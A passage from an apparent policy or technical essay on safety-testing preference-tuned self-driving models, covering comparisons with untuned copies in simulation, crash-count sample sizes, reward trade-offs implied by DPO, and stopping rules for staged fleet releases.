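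5. Check the trade-offs that the learned reward implies.
6. If the tuned model passes, release it in stages, with written rules for when to stop.

The extra training for the untuned copy matters because DriveDPO's experiment had no such control. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a refined policy again on the same types of hard cases. They also criticise papers for not reporting how long a model takes to respond. Alpamayo-R1, a model they cite, takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres. The simulation should include the model's delay and realistic camera images, which AlpaSim, a simulator they describe, generates as the car moves.

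Running the scenes without the filter shows how tuning changed the model, and running them with the filter shows how safe the model and filter are together. If tuning makes the model worse alone but the two remain equally safe together, the filter is compensating for the damage, and the car would be at greater risk whenever the filter failed or its sensors missed something.

Simulation makes the required numbers manageable. If tuning has no effect, ruling out an increase by a factor of $k$ with the same 95% confidence and 80% chance of success takes about $12.4/(\ln k)^2$ severe crashes with each model, or 75 to rule out a 50% increase and about 1,360 to rule out a 10% increase. If one run in 100 ends in a severe crash, 1,360 crashes would take 136,000 runs, or about 760 hours of simulated driving at 20 seconds per run. The runs would have to cover many different scenes, because runs on small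 variations of a few scenes tend to fail together.

When results are also broken down by hazard, with 44 types of scene and a 5% significance threshold, about two types would appear to have become more dangerous by chance alone. The developer should test any such types again on fresh scenes before accepting the increase as real or dismissing it as noise.

The indifference-point calculation described earlier can test a learned reward, including the one that DPO implies, which is $\beta\,g(y)$ up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same scene. Suppose $\beta\,g(y)$ is 2 for passing a cyclist cleanly, 0 for waiting and −6 for hitting the cyclist. Under this reward, three clean passes offset one collision. The model may still drive well in scenes where it can tell which action is safe, but its developer shouldn't rely on that reward to decide how much risk is acceptable.

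### Stopping rules

A staged release starts with few cars and expands only if they do well. Suppose the existing fleet has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and the rule is to pause the new release after its first serious crash. The table shows how often the release would be paused if the new model were as safe as the existing fleet, and if it were only as safe as average human drivers.

| Miles in the trial | Chance of a pause at 0.01 per million | Chance of a pause at 0.21 per million |
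|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 19% |
| 5 million | 5% | 65% |
| 14.3 million | 13% | 95% |

The rule rarely stops a good release, but it would miss most bad ones in the first million miles. Early stages therefore need other warning signs, such as how often the safety filter intervenes or how often the car breaks a traffic law. A single illegal pass of a school bus could be enough to stop a release, even if nobody is hurt. Developers should write these rules before they deploy the first car, because after a crash it is easy to find reasons not to count it.

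### Whether this is too strict

Developers could object that imitation and reinforcement learning don't face a test like this. The UN rules apply a technology-neutral standard to the finished system. If a tuned car is safer than human drivers, asking whether it would have been even safer without one stage of training may seem pointless. Delay also leads to more deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that failing to recognise a safer car needlessly prolongs the risks of human driving, and NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025.

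Any major change to a driving model should have to pass a road trial this strict. The comparison with an untuned copy is an extra requirement, but it needs only simulator time, not more road miles. Reinforcement learning should be tested against an untuned copy too, since it caused far more failures than it repaired in Guan and Li's experiment. Preference tuning needs the comparison because its priorities are harder to inspect. An engineer can read a collision penalty of 10 in a hand-written reward and see that it is far too low, but a set of preference pairs contains no such number.

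The objection is stronger when preferences have a limited role. If a developer uses them only to choose the most comfortable of several trajectories that an independently tested filter has accepted, tuning is much less likely to cause severe harm. The developer could then reasonably skip the runs without the filter, but would still need to test whether the filter detects the hazards it is supposed to stop.
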